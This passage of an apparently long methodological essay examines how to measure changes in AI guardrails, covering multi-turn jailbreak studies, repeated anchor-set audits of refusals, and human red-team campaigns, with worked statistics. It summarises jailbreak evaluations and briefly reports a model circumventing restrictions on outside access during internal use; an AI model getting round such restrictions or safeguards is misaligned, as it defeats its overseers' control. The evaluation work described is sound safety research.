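Gibbs and colleagues ran each version of an attack only once, so many attacks can work in one format and fail in the other by chance. If every attack had a 50% chance of success in either format, two thirds of the attacks that worked at least once would work in only one of them. It would be better evidence of an effect if most of these attacks worked in the same format, as they did for Claude 3 Opus. But the percentages for that model could come from as few as 12 successful attacks, with five that worked only in several messages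 and one that worked only in a single message. If the format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that random variation could affect the size of the difference, although they think it is unlikely to explain all of it.

The models also misunderstood many of the attacks. Among those that a model understood, the success rates were 28.7% in one message and 36.1% in several, so confusion may have hidden part of the effect. This comparison is less reliable, because a model may have understood different attacks in each format.

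Gibbs and colleagues also tested separate filters. One was NeMo Guardrails, an existing system that asks a language model whether a message is harmful. Using GPT-4, it let through 51.8% of the attacks sent as one message and none of those sent in pieces. But it also flagged 96.1% of completely harmless conversations sent in pieces, so it was blocking almost everything sent that way. The researchers' own filter, also using GPT-4, let through 14.1% of the single-message attacks and none of those sent in pieces, while flagging 2.1% of the harmless conversations.

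Part of the advantage on split attacks comes from the scoring rule, which counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged any of its messages. Splitting therefore gave the filter more chances to flag a conversation, whether or not it was harmful.

Splitting an ordinary request across several turns can also make it harder for a model. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) divides instructions this way and includes a single-turn version as a control. Jordan cites it as evidence that models generally get worse over multiple turns. A guardrail test therefore needs harmless split requests too. If the model also handles those worse, a rise in harmful answers may be part of a wider problem with long conversations.

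*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on a much larger scale. People in a public competition had tried to make a simulated bank's AI agent send money to recipients that its policy didn't allow. Uchibeke replayed their attempts on 14 models, sending either all of a person's messages in order or only the last one. He counted a completed payment to a forbidden recipient as a failure, so the scoring didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

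Across the three policy levels that allowed some recipients and forbade others, with no extra payment check, the models made 10 forbidden payments in 39,324 runs when given only the last message. When given the full sequence, they made 130 in 37,518 runs, a rate almost 14 times as high. But 112 of the 130 came from one of the nine attack categories, and 111 of those came from just 103 attempts in eight of the competition's sessions. In the other eight categories combined, the count rose from 9 to 18, which could be chance, especially since attempts from the same session tend to resemble one another.

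The experiment doesn't isolate length, because sending only the last message also removes everything the person wrote earlier. An attack that depends on an earlier message can't work without it. What the result does show is that one narrow weakness can produce most of an average "multi-turn effect". (Uchibeke founded the company that develops the payment check tested in the same benchmark. This conflict of interest has more bearing on the benchmark's results for that check than on the comparison of turns.)

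A conversation may also give an attacker more tries than a single message does. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *MT-JailBench* by running five multi-turn attack methods against four models under two budgets. The generous budget followed each method's original settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges. The limited budget allowed at most 10, with the same restrictions on retries for every method. Switching to the limited budget changed success rates by between +5.0 and −35.9 percentage points. Against GPT-5, one method's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while another's barely changed. A fair comparison between a single message and a ten-turn conversation should therefore allow ten tries at the single message.

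### Histories that the model would not have produced

To test the effect of precedent, the researcher needs a conversation in which the model has already given a harmful answer. The tested model may almost never give one, so the researcher can write the answer or copy it from another model. The tested model then continues a conversation it would not have had, and it may react to the answer's unfamiliar style or to the fact that the answer contradicts its usual behaviour. A high failure rate after such a history may be a poor guide to how often the model fails in real use.

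Jordan avoided this problem by leaving each model's own reply in the conversation, but then the researcher can't guarantee what the reply will be. The models declined the extreme version in 82% to 100% of trials, so some of the "refusal" histories contained no refusal. Dropping those trials would bring back selection bias, because the trials in which a model refuses may differ from the others. Jordan's main results therefore include every trial. In a check that kept only the trials with refusals, the gain for Opus 5 was 33.7 points instead of 36.5, so the choice made little difference for that model.

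As a compromise, when a model refuses the earlier request only some of the time, the researcher can send that request repeatedly, save one refusal and one harmful answer, and continue from each, so that the model wrote the reply in both histories. This doesn't work for requests that the model always refuses, which are often the ones that matter most.

*APort Vault* replays only the user's messages and lets the tested model write its own replies, which creates a different mismatch. The user wrote each message in response to the original agent. If that agent refused and the tested model doesn't, the user's next message may be an argument against a refusal that the tested model never made.

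The problem becomes more serious when an auditor compares two versions of a model. Suppose both versions fail on the final request 30% of the time after an earlier harmful answer and 5% of the time after an earlier refusal. The old version gives the earlier harmful answer in 40% of conversations, and the new one in 2%. In use, the old version fails on the final request in 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15% of conversations, and the new one in 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.5%. The fixed-request test correctly finds that the two versions fail at the same rate after each history, but it misses the improvement that comes from the new version rarely giving the earlier harmful answer. To find the overall change, the auditor also needs to know how often each version produces each history, just as separating a weaker filter from a change in the requests requires knowing the share of each kind of request.

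OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed, such as getting around restrictions on outside access. It paused use of the model and built new evaluations from these incidents, on the principle that tests should match the mix and length of trajectories in real use. OpenAI reports that doing better on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept the model aligned for longer.

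OpenAI then replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. It reports that these caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity, but it gives no rates. In a footnote, it warns that a replay may not produce the same misaligned action, because of randomness and because OpenAI can't reconstruct the environment perfectly. A replay without misaligned actions is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away. Applying the old and new safeguards to the same replayed actions would measure what the new ones added.

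Tests built from incidents combine the length, topic and precedents of real use, so they can reveal a failure without showing which of these caused it. To look for the cause, a researcher could rerun a real trajectory from just before the failure, changing one part of its history at a time. For example, they could replace an earlier harmful answer with a refusal, or replace the irrelevant middle of the conversation with harmless text of the same length.

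## Audits that repeat the same prompts for months

The same approach works over calendar time if the prompts stay identical and only the date changes. The auditor needs an anchor set, a fixed list of prompts to resend at every measurement.

An anchor set removes the mix effect by construction. If each prompt counts as its own kind of request, its share of the total is the same in both periods. Every term of the mix effect is then zero, which leaves only the filter effect:

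F′ − F = Σ sₖ (f′ₖ − fₖ)

The interaction also disappears, so the auditor no longer has to choose an order. The audit has no users who could adapt or drop out. A measured change can still come from chance or from the scoring, and it applies only to the anchor set's mix of requests. In the worked example with mild, medium and severe requests, an anchor set that matched the early mix would show a rise of 0.6 points, although the weaker filter adds 1.5 points on the later requests.

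### Two releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early audit of this kind, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they used 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly. They sent each question both on its own and inside a popular jailbreak prompt, and labelled every response to the plain version by hand. The table gives the share of questions that each release answered directly.

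| Model | Version of the question | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plain | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | Jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

The drop in the number of plain questions GPT-4 answered is too large to be chance. The rise for GPT-3.5, from two in the March release to eight in the June release, is less certain. If the eight included the original two, a change that one-sided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If the eight were all different questions, that probability would be 11%.

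GPT-4 may have become better at recognising harmful questions, or it may have become more reluctant to answer in general. The sensitive questions can't show which, because none of them were harmless. Chen and colleagues also gave the models 1,506 questions from opinion polls, and the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. A lower threshold for refusing would explain why it answered fewer questions of both kinds, although OpenAI could also have trained GPT-4 separately not to give opinions.

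There is a wider dispute over whether changes like these mean that a model has got worse. Two of the paper's other results show why, because in both cases GPT-4's behaviour had changed but the headline score described the change poorly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests dropped from 52% to 10% because the June release put formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The test contained 500 of each, and the June release called nearly all of them composite, so it would have scored close to zero on primes alone and close to 100% on composites alone.

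An anchor set with both harmful and harmless items is easier to interpret. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, tested the March and June releases of GPT-3.5 as comment moderators for 95 Reddit communities. For each community, they took 500 comments that human moderators had removed and 500 they had left up, and gave both releases the same comments and prompts. The median recall, the share of removed comments that the model would also have removed, fell from 63% to 40%. An auditor who had sent only the removed comments would have concluded that the filter got much weaker.

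Median precision rose from 75% to 83%. Precision is the share of the model's removals that the human moderators had also made. With equal numbers of removed and kept comments, the false alarm rate is R(1 − P)/P, where R is recall and P is precision. The values of d′ and c below are calculated using this rate.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 63% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 21% | 8% |
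| d′ (sensitivity) | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| c (threshold) | 0.24 | 0.82 |

By these figures, the threshold rose and sensitivity stayed the same. The match in sensitivity is partly luck, because combining medians from 95 communities is only approximate. If d′ is calculated from the median accuracies (68% and 63%) instead of precision, it falls from 0.94 to 0.83, so the model may also have lost some sensitivity. But most of the change still looks like a higher threshold.

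### How AI Watchman works

Comparing two releases covers only two points in time. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a system that repeats its audit automatically. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected up to ten Wikipedia pages for each topic, 3,121 different pages in all, and used a fixed revision of each page so that later edits couldn't change the text.

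AI Watchman puts the words "repeat after me:" before each page and sends it to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model. It also sends DeepSeek a Chinese translation. A round takes about ten days, so a new one starts every two weeks. The system counts a response as a refusal if it contains certain error codes or a phrase from a list that the researchers compiled by reading each model's first-round responses. Every week, it also sends the page text alone to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a publicly available safety classifier.

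The moderation endpoint is a check on the audit itself. In nine complete runs between June and September 2025, it flagged 89 or 90 of 3,774 items. This total is higher than 3,121 because some pages belong to more than one topic. DeepSeek was nearly as steady in English, with 94 to 98 refusals per complete run. The audit itself therefore doesn't produce large swings. It also detects expected differences between models. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

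Dai and colleagues highlight two changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. The whole increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and GPT-5's stated reasons included medical instructions and dosages. About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30%.

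The researchers note that the first change coincided with news about the war in Gaza and the second with a Texas bill on abortion medication. They don't claim that either event caused a policy change.

### Testing the two findings

These large percentages come from a small number of pages. If the Israel topic had ten pages, refusals rose from two to six, and AI Watchman sends each page only once per round. If every page had a constant 40% chance of refusal, ten pages would go from two or fewer refusals in one round to six or more in the next about 3% of the time. That would be unusual for a single topic, but the audit covers 421 topics, so some could show a jump this large by chance.

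The starting point is also weak because GPT-4.1's run of 18 August contains only 2,650 of the 3,774 items. An incomplete run brings back the mix effect that an anchor set is supposed to remove. For example, DeepSeek's English refusal rate was 4.7% in a run on 29 August with only 1,480 items, compared with about 2.5% in complete runs. It refused 69 items, fewer than usual, but the partial run apparently included most of the pages that it tends to refuse. The higher rate therefore probably doesn't mean that DeepSeek had become stricter. An auditor can avoid this error by comparing only the items that appear in both runs.

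For abortion, Dai and colleagues sent four pages again, 100 times each. They chose the pages because of GPT-4.1's results, so the reruns are mainly evidence about that model.

| Page | In the regular runs | Refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Never refused | 0 |

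The other 12 responses for "Abortion" also failed to repeat the text, but without an explicit refusal, so the new refusals were not one-off accidents. More surprisingly, GPT-4.1 refused the "Anti-abortion movements" page three times out of four, although the regular audit had never recorded a refusal for it. A single run can easily miss a page that the model refuses only some of the time.

The published results are also some evidence that the refusals increased. They list three GPT-4.1 runs before the abortion rate reached 30%, one of them incomplete. A page with a constant 75% chance of refusal would avoid refusal in two runs about 6% of the time and in three runs about 2% of the time. But the comparison is between 100 later reruns and a few single earlier runs. To measure the change properly, the researchers would have needed repeated runs from before it happened, which they could no longer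 collect unless OpenAI still offered the earlier system.

The evidence for GPT-5's rise in abortion refusals is weaker. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), a follow-up article co-written by one of AI Watchman's creators, Metaxa, reports that these refusals returned to their earlier level a week later. A brief policy change could produce this pattern, but so could chance. If GPT-5 had always refused each of the two pages 30% of the time, independently, it would refuse both in 9% of runs. The article also makes a more cautious claim about Israel, that GPT-4.1's refusals "may have substantially increased".

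### Refusals because of length

In the longer series, July's figures are hard to compare with September's because AI Watchman changed its procedure on 15 August 2025. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of its 166 refusals gave the length of the text as a reason. After the change, AI Watchman responded to such refusals by cutting the page to its first 19,000 characters and trying again, and it counted a refusal only if the model also refused the shorter text. If half of those 103 refusals had been reversed on a retry, the count would have dropped from 166 to about 115 with no change in the model. The new procedure can't explain the rises in Israel or abortion refusals, because those comparisons use runs from after the change.

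Even with the retries, length accounted for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Overall, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of items and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Dai and colleagues take this as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. Without the length refusals, however, the rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%, so most of the gap may have nothing to do with the topics of the pages.

The stated reason for a refusal isn't always convincing, though. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its length, but it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. If some length refusals were really about the topic, removing them all understates the difference between the models.

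### Refusals of harmless text

AI Watchman mainly tracks false refusals. The pages come from an encyclopedia, and the model only has to repeat text it already has, so when GPT-5 refuses a page on the history of abortion, it is refusing a harmless request. False refusals affect access to information, which is what the researchers wanted to study, but counting them doesn't measure how often harmful answers get through.

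Refusals on these pages could rise because the filter's threshold fell or because its sensitivity did, but only a lower threshold would also block more harmful requests. A fall in refusals is just as ambiguous. Chen and colleagues' sensitive questions have the opposite limitation, because they can't reveal false refusals.

Refusals can also fall because the model starts avoiding the request in another way. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat a passage about Taiwan. By April, it was replacing the passage with text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman doesn't count this as a refusal, so its chart would make the model look more permissive.

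### Newer results and methods

In a 2026 audit, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan (2026) summarises this result in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* but points out that neither this audit nor similar studies report the smallest change they could detect.

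His first remedy is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how much they differ by chance. Chen and colleagues had done something similar with the opinion questions. Two runs of the March release of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June release disagreed on 7.0%. The two releases differed from each other on 27% of answers, so most of that difference came from the update.

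*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple statistic for such comparisons. If g(x) is the type of response that a version gives to request x, such as an answer or a refusal, then the drift between versions t and t + 1 is

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

D counts changes in both directions, so it can reveal changes that cancel out in the overall rate. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. However, D isn't zero for an unchanged model that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt. A page with a 75% chance of refusal gives different outcomes in two runs 37.5% of the time. An auditor should therefore compare D between versions with D between two runs of the same version.

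Kaplan also wants auditors who find no change to state how large a change they could have missed. If an auditor sends 35 harmful requests to two versions and every outcome stays the same, the true share of such requests with a different outcome could still be as high as 8%, at the 95% confidence level.

To test his method, he fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved almost the same as a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, it behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An audit that always uses the default setting could miss such a change, which might affect users when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. These were deliberate changes to small models,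 so they don't show how often a developer's updates have this effect.

Sending each prompt several times reduces the effect of chance variation but costs more. Metaxa and Engler recommend sending each prompt 15 to 25 times. Dai and colleagues estimated that one run a week on DeepSeek and the two GPT models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Sending each prompt 20 times would raise that to about $224,000 to $286,000.

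The auditor could use fewer prompts by repeating only the pages whose outcomes vary. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused and sometimes answered 173 pages, and sending each of these 20 times would take about as many prompts as one more full run. But this would have missed "Anti-abortion movements", which GPT-4.1 had never refused before the reruns, so the auditor should also repeat a random sample of the other pages.

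### The limits of anchor sets

Even a trivial change to a prompt can affect whether a model refuses it. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), which is mainly about hidden statistical marks in AI-generated text, also records refusals of harmless prompts by Claude Fable 5.1. The model refused 44% of prompts containing a string of forty digits with spaces between them, but none of those containing the same digits without spaces. None of the paper's follow-up tests in November produced a refusal. The lack of refusals would be evidence of a changed filter only if the November prompts matched the earlier ones exactly, including the spacing.

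A public anchor set can also end up in a model's training data. AI Watchman's pages are all public, and a developer could train a model to repeat them without changing how it treats similar text. An auditor can keep some prompts private and check whether results improve more on the public prompts than on the private ones. But the developer receives the private prompts once the auditor sends them, so the auditor has to replace them from time to time.

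Training on similar prompts may be enough to distort the results. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. In his own experiments, answers to the questions that looked most like tests changed at least as much as answers to the others, but he doesn't rule out the problem.

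Anchor sets also become outdated. AI Watchman's text dates from June 2025, and the GPT models sometimes refused pages because the pages described events after the model's training data ended. A newer model may know about those events and repeat the page, so refusals could fall without any change in policy. For harmful requests, the larger problem is that people start making requests that the anchor set doesn't include.

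*RADE* recommends testing each update on both a persistent set of prompts and a fresh one. Comparing this month's fresh set with last month's would confuse changes in the prompts with changes in the filter, so the auditor should send the same fresh prompts to both versions. If the old version will soon be unavailable, the auditor can add new prompts a few rounds before retiring old ones and run both sets on the same system during the overlap.

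A model may behave differently through an API, the interface for software developers, than in the consumer product. Dai and colleagues approximated ChatGPT by counting a page as blocked if either the GPT model or the moderation endpoint flagged it. Metaxa and Engler list several things that can make a product differ from its underlying model, including extra filters, system prompts and stored memories about the user. An API audit would miss a change in any of these.

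A model's name doesn't reliably tell an auditor which version they are testing, either. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that all offer dated or otherwise versioned model names. Many also offer general names that point to whichever version is current, but only two of the nine publish a central list of which version each general name refers to. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat", the name AI Watchman uses, several times since May 2024.

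A dated model name doesn't hold the whole system constant, because the provider can still change the classifiers or system prompt around the model. To narrow down the cause of a change, an auditor can send the anchor set to both the dated name and the general one. If only the general name's results change, the provider has probably switched it to a new model version. If both change at the same time, the cause is more likely something around the model or the auditor's own scoring.

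## Human red-team campaigns against successive versions

Human red-teamers invent new attacks for each version of a system, so their tests don't become outdated the way an anchor set does. But the testers improve with practice, hear about each other's discoveries and work harder when there is a prize, so a second campaign can produce different results even if the guardrail hasn't changed.

Campaigns mostly report the share of attempts that succeed, the number of successful attacks (breaks), or the hours of expert work before the first break.

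The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants held 271,588 chats with AI agents and could submit an attack for a verdict after seeing the agent's response. They made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of chats. Participants who learn to recognise failed attacks and not submit them raise the success rate per submission without getting better at attacking.

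The number of breaks grows with the number of red-teamers and the hours they work. It also grows when someone reuses a successful attack on other requests, so one discovery can count many times.

The number of hours to a first break more closely reflects how much work an attacker has to do, which is what a developer wants to know. But it also depends on luck and on what the tester knew at the start. If a guardrail takes an average of eight hours to break and the hazard rate is constant, about 12% of testers will succeed within the first hour and about 14% will need more than 16 hours.

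### Ten minutes and seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI systems, compares two systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Expert red-teamers tested each system for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to find one in the first system and over seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

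Practice can't explain why the second attack took longer, because more experienced testers should have been faster. A looser definition of success can't either, because AISI reports success rates of 98% for the first attack and 89% for the second, and raising the second to 98% would presumably have taken even longer. Prizes are unlikely to matter, since AISI's red team are employees. A different group of testers could still explain the difference, because AISI doesn't say how many took part or whether the same people did both tests.

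Published attacks are a bigger problem for this comparison. The 10 minutes cover finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, but not the original work of discovering it. The second system required a new attack, so part of the 40-fold difference may come from how much the public knew about each system. If someone published the second attack, the next tester might need only minutes to break the same guardrail.

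Each time is also a single observation. If the two systems were equally hard to break, with a constant chance of being broken at any moment, the second would still take at least 40 times as long as the first in about 2% of such comparisons. A gap that large would be fairly strong evidence that the second system was harder to break if the pair had been chosen in advance, but AISI presents this pair as an example and has studied more than 30 systems.

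The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the difference between the 10-minute and seven-hour systems as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. AISI refers to them only as two leading systems, though that description suggests successive versions of one product, and says its report isn't meant to compare specific models or developers. The report also shows that two recent models from different providers differed more than tenfold on biological misuse. If the 10-minute and seven-hour systems also came from different companies, much of the gap could be a difference between companies rather than a trend. The type of request matters too. For one model, a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for requests outside biology and five hours for biological ones. AISI warns that progress "can seem rapid or very muted"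 depending on which systems and categories it measures.

The second system was very probably harder to break. AISI attributes such gains to extra layers of safeguards, including real-time monitoring, and to companies fixing jailbreaks faster. But the 40-fold figure doesn't estimate how quickly guardrails in general are improving.

In the system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), OpenAI reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak. The drop from the earlier figure of seven hours does not show that guardrails weakened, because this test was about cyber misuse and the jailbreak had to work on a set of requests that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the six hours may describe a system that the public never used.

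As automated tools improve, testers can try more attacks in an hour, so the expert time needed to first break a guardrail can fall even if the guardrail stays the same. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI's testers using a custom program to send thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

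### Anthropic's two campaigns

Anthropic ran two large tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, both on versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first was a bug bounty that invited outside red-teamers to attack a prototype. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic improved the system and then ran the second test, a public demo with questions about chemical weapons.

| | Bug bounty | Public demo |
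|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days, February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on day 3 |
| People who got all answers by any means | Not reported | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Red-teamers found a universal jailbreak in the second campaign but not in the first, which is hardly evidence that the later system was weaker. If they find one per 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time.

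The later system looks much worse if success means getting detailed answers to every question, but that count isn't comparable with the bounty's zero. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, or one per 925 hours. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours is only about 4%. However, the bounty's zero refers only to single jailbreaks that worked on all ten questions, and Anthropic ruled that two of the four participants had not used a universal jailbreak and that a third was a borderline case. Anthropic's paper on the classifiers also words the bounty result differently, in terms of how detailed the answers were.

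Willison was disappointed that the bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a gap. Counting partial jailbreaks would help with comparisons too, since two campaigns that each produce dozens of them are much easier to compare than one that produces no universal jailbreaks and another that produces one.

The participants and their incentives also differed. Anthropic invited people to the bounty but let anyone try the demo. All 339 people counted in the demo had passed the first question, so Anthropic apparently left out those who gave up earlier. The demo also had an automated grader that told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic says this feedback made the task easier than a real attack.

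The demo's daily results are more informative, because Anthropic didn't change the classifiers while it ran. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on days 6 and 7. The change must therefore have come from the participants or from chance. By then, participants had had more practice and more time to work through the questions. The prize may have drawn in new people or more effort, and some participants may have shared what they found. Anthropic doesn't give the hours worked each day, so readers can't separate these explanations. If Anthropic had switched to a new version on day 6, an observer would probably have concluded that the new version was weaker.

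Scoring errors had little effect. The grader wrongly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, but most people submitted again. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader with fixes would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. It also regraded the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

### Public competitions

Public competitions involve far more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and broke the models' policies more than 62,000 times. That is about 3.4% of attempts, close to the 3.2% of chats in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The two competitions used different models, tasks and rules, so the similar rates don't show that agents were equally vulnerable in both. The headline success rate in the earlier competition also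 divides the breaks by the number of user sessions, not attempts.

Waves within one competition can also be hard to compare. Dziemian and colleagues describe a preliminary wave with four harmful behaviours for participants to elicit, followed by two main waves over two weeks with 37 behaviours in total. They left the preliminary wave out of their results. Participants could have succeeded more often in the next wave because they had practised, or less often because the behaviours were harder to elicit. Even if the behaviours stayed the same, the people who return for a later wave may be the ones who did well in the first.

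What people learn from attacking one system helps them attack others. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a selection of the successful attacks also worked when replayed on two models that hadn't been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Participants who have already broken one version therefore probably start with an advantage against the next.

Replaying the same old attacks on both versions prevents improvements in the testers' skill from affecting the comparison. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports such a test with 1,810 attacks from competitions held in 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. But nobody adapted the attacks to Astra, as testers would in a live campaign, so the 8.5% may understate how often a determined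 attacker would succeed.

### Campaigns that end without a break

If a tester gives up after ten hours, the time to a first break is censored, meaning the auditor knows only that it exceeds ten hours. Censoring affects the strongest guardrails most.

Leaving out the unfinished attempts can reverse a result. Suppose five testers work on each of two versions, with a ten-hour limit.

| | Version A | Version B |
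|---|---|---|
| Hours to first break | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 4, 6, and three unfinished at 10 |
| Average of finished attempts | 6.2 | 5 |
| Median of all attempts | 6 | More than 10 |
| Total hours worked per break | 6.2 | 20 |

Version B seems weaker if the auditor averages only the attempts that ended in a break, even though three of its five testers never broke it. The median avoids this error without assuming anything about the hazard. The last row includes every tester's hours, but it estimates the average time to a break only if the hazard is constant.

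*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a minimum cost for models on which a search found no jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, ran 1,500 combinations of known attacks against each of four models. This was a systematic search, not a human campaign, but the same reasoning applies. A first universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts their cost above $14,200. That minimum depends on the size of the search, so doubling the search and still finding nothing would roughly double it, with no change in either model. The shared minimum also doesn't mean that the two models are equally strong.

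When testers report no jailbreaks, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort they made. OpenAI says that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met its criteria, but it doesn't say how many hours they spent. The criteria were also demanding, because a jailbreak had to produce forbidden help without making the model much less capable. In the GPT-5.5 test, AISI's jailbreak counted because it got forbidden content on every request. The two results therefore don't show that jailbreaks went from taking six hours to find to being impossible to find. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to Astra's internal reasoning, did find new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

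In Anthropic's bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreaks. If every hour had the same chance of success, this would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was no higher than one per 1,000 hours. But the participants averaged about 16 hours each, which isn't equivalent to one expert working for 3,000 hours. If people typically need 30 hours of practice before they have any chance, most of those hours tested very little.

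People may also stop because they are stuck. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 504 registrants, of whom 217 took part. About 98% of the active players finished the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one. Some of the rest may have run out of time. If others quit because they had no ideas left, the Kaplan-Meier estimator would make the final task look easier than it was, as with users who leave after a refusal.

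### Testing the versions in both orders

Most campaigns test the old version first and the new one later, so whatever testers learn from the first helps them attack the second. OpenAI acknowledges that outside testers who work on several launches become familiar with its policies and safeguards and refine their methods. A crossover design can measure this learning effect by randomly assigning half of the teams to test version A and then version B, and the other half to test them in the opposite order.

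| Order | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A takes 8 hours | B takes 4 hours |
| B, then A | B takes 8 hours | A takes 4 hours |

An auditor who saw only the first group's results would conclude that B is half as hard to break as A, and one who saw only the second group's would conclude the reverse. Each version takes an average of six hours across the two groups, so neither is stronger, and the difference within each group comes entirely from learning.

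The same design works when the versions do differ. Suppose B takes v times as long as A for equally experienced teams, and a second test takes l times as long as a first. The ratio of B's time to A's is then v × l in the first group and v / l in the second. Multiplying the two ratios cancels the learning:

v = √(ratio in first group × ratio in second group)

In the example, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, so v is 1 and l is 0.5. Now suppose B is twice as hard to break as A, and learning still halves the time. Teams that start with A take 8 hours on each version, while teams that start with B take 16 hours on B and then 4 on A. The ratios are 1 and 4, so v is 2. An auditor who only had teams start with A would have seen 8 hours for both versions and missed the improvement.

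This calculation assumes that testing A helps with B as much as testing B helps with A. That may be false if B has all of A's safeguards and some new ones, because a team that has broken B may find A very easy to break. The auditor can check by comparing only each team's first test, which no earlier session has influenced. This requires more teams, because it compares different people.

The teams also have to keep their findings to themselves, and the old version must still be available. Even then, a crossover removes only the effect of what the teams learn during the experiment. By the time B exists, people may have published A's weaknesses, and a team that has never tested A can look them up. The time needed to break A will then be short in both orders, as it was for the system that AISI broke in 10 minutes, and B will seem stronger partly because fewer people have attacked it.

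## Conversation logs: how users respond to refusals

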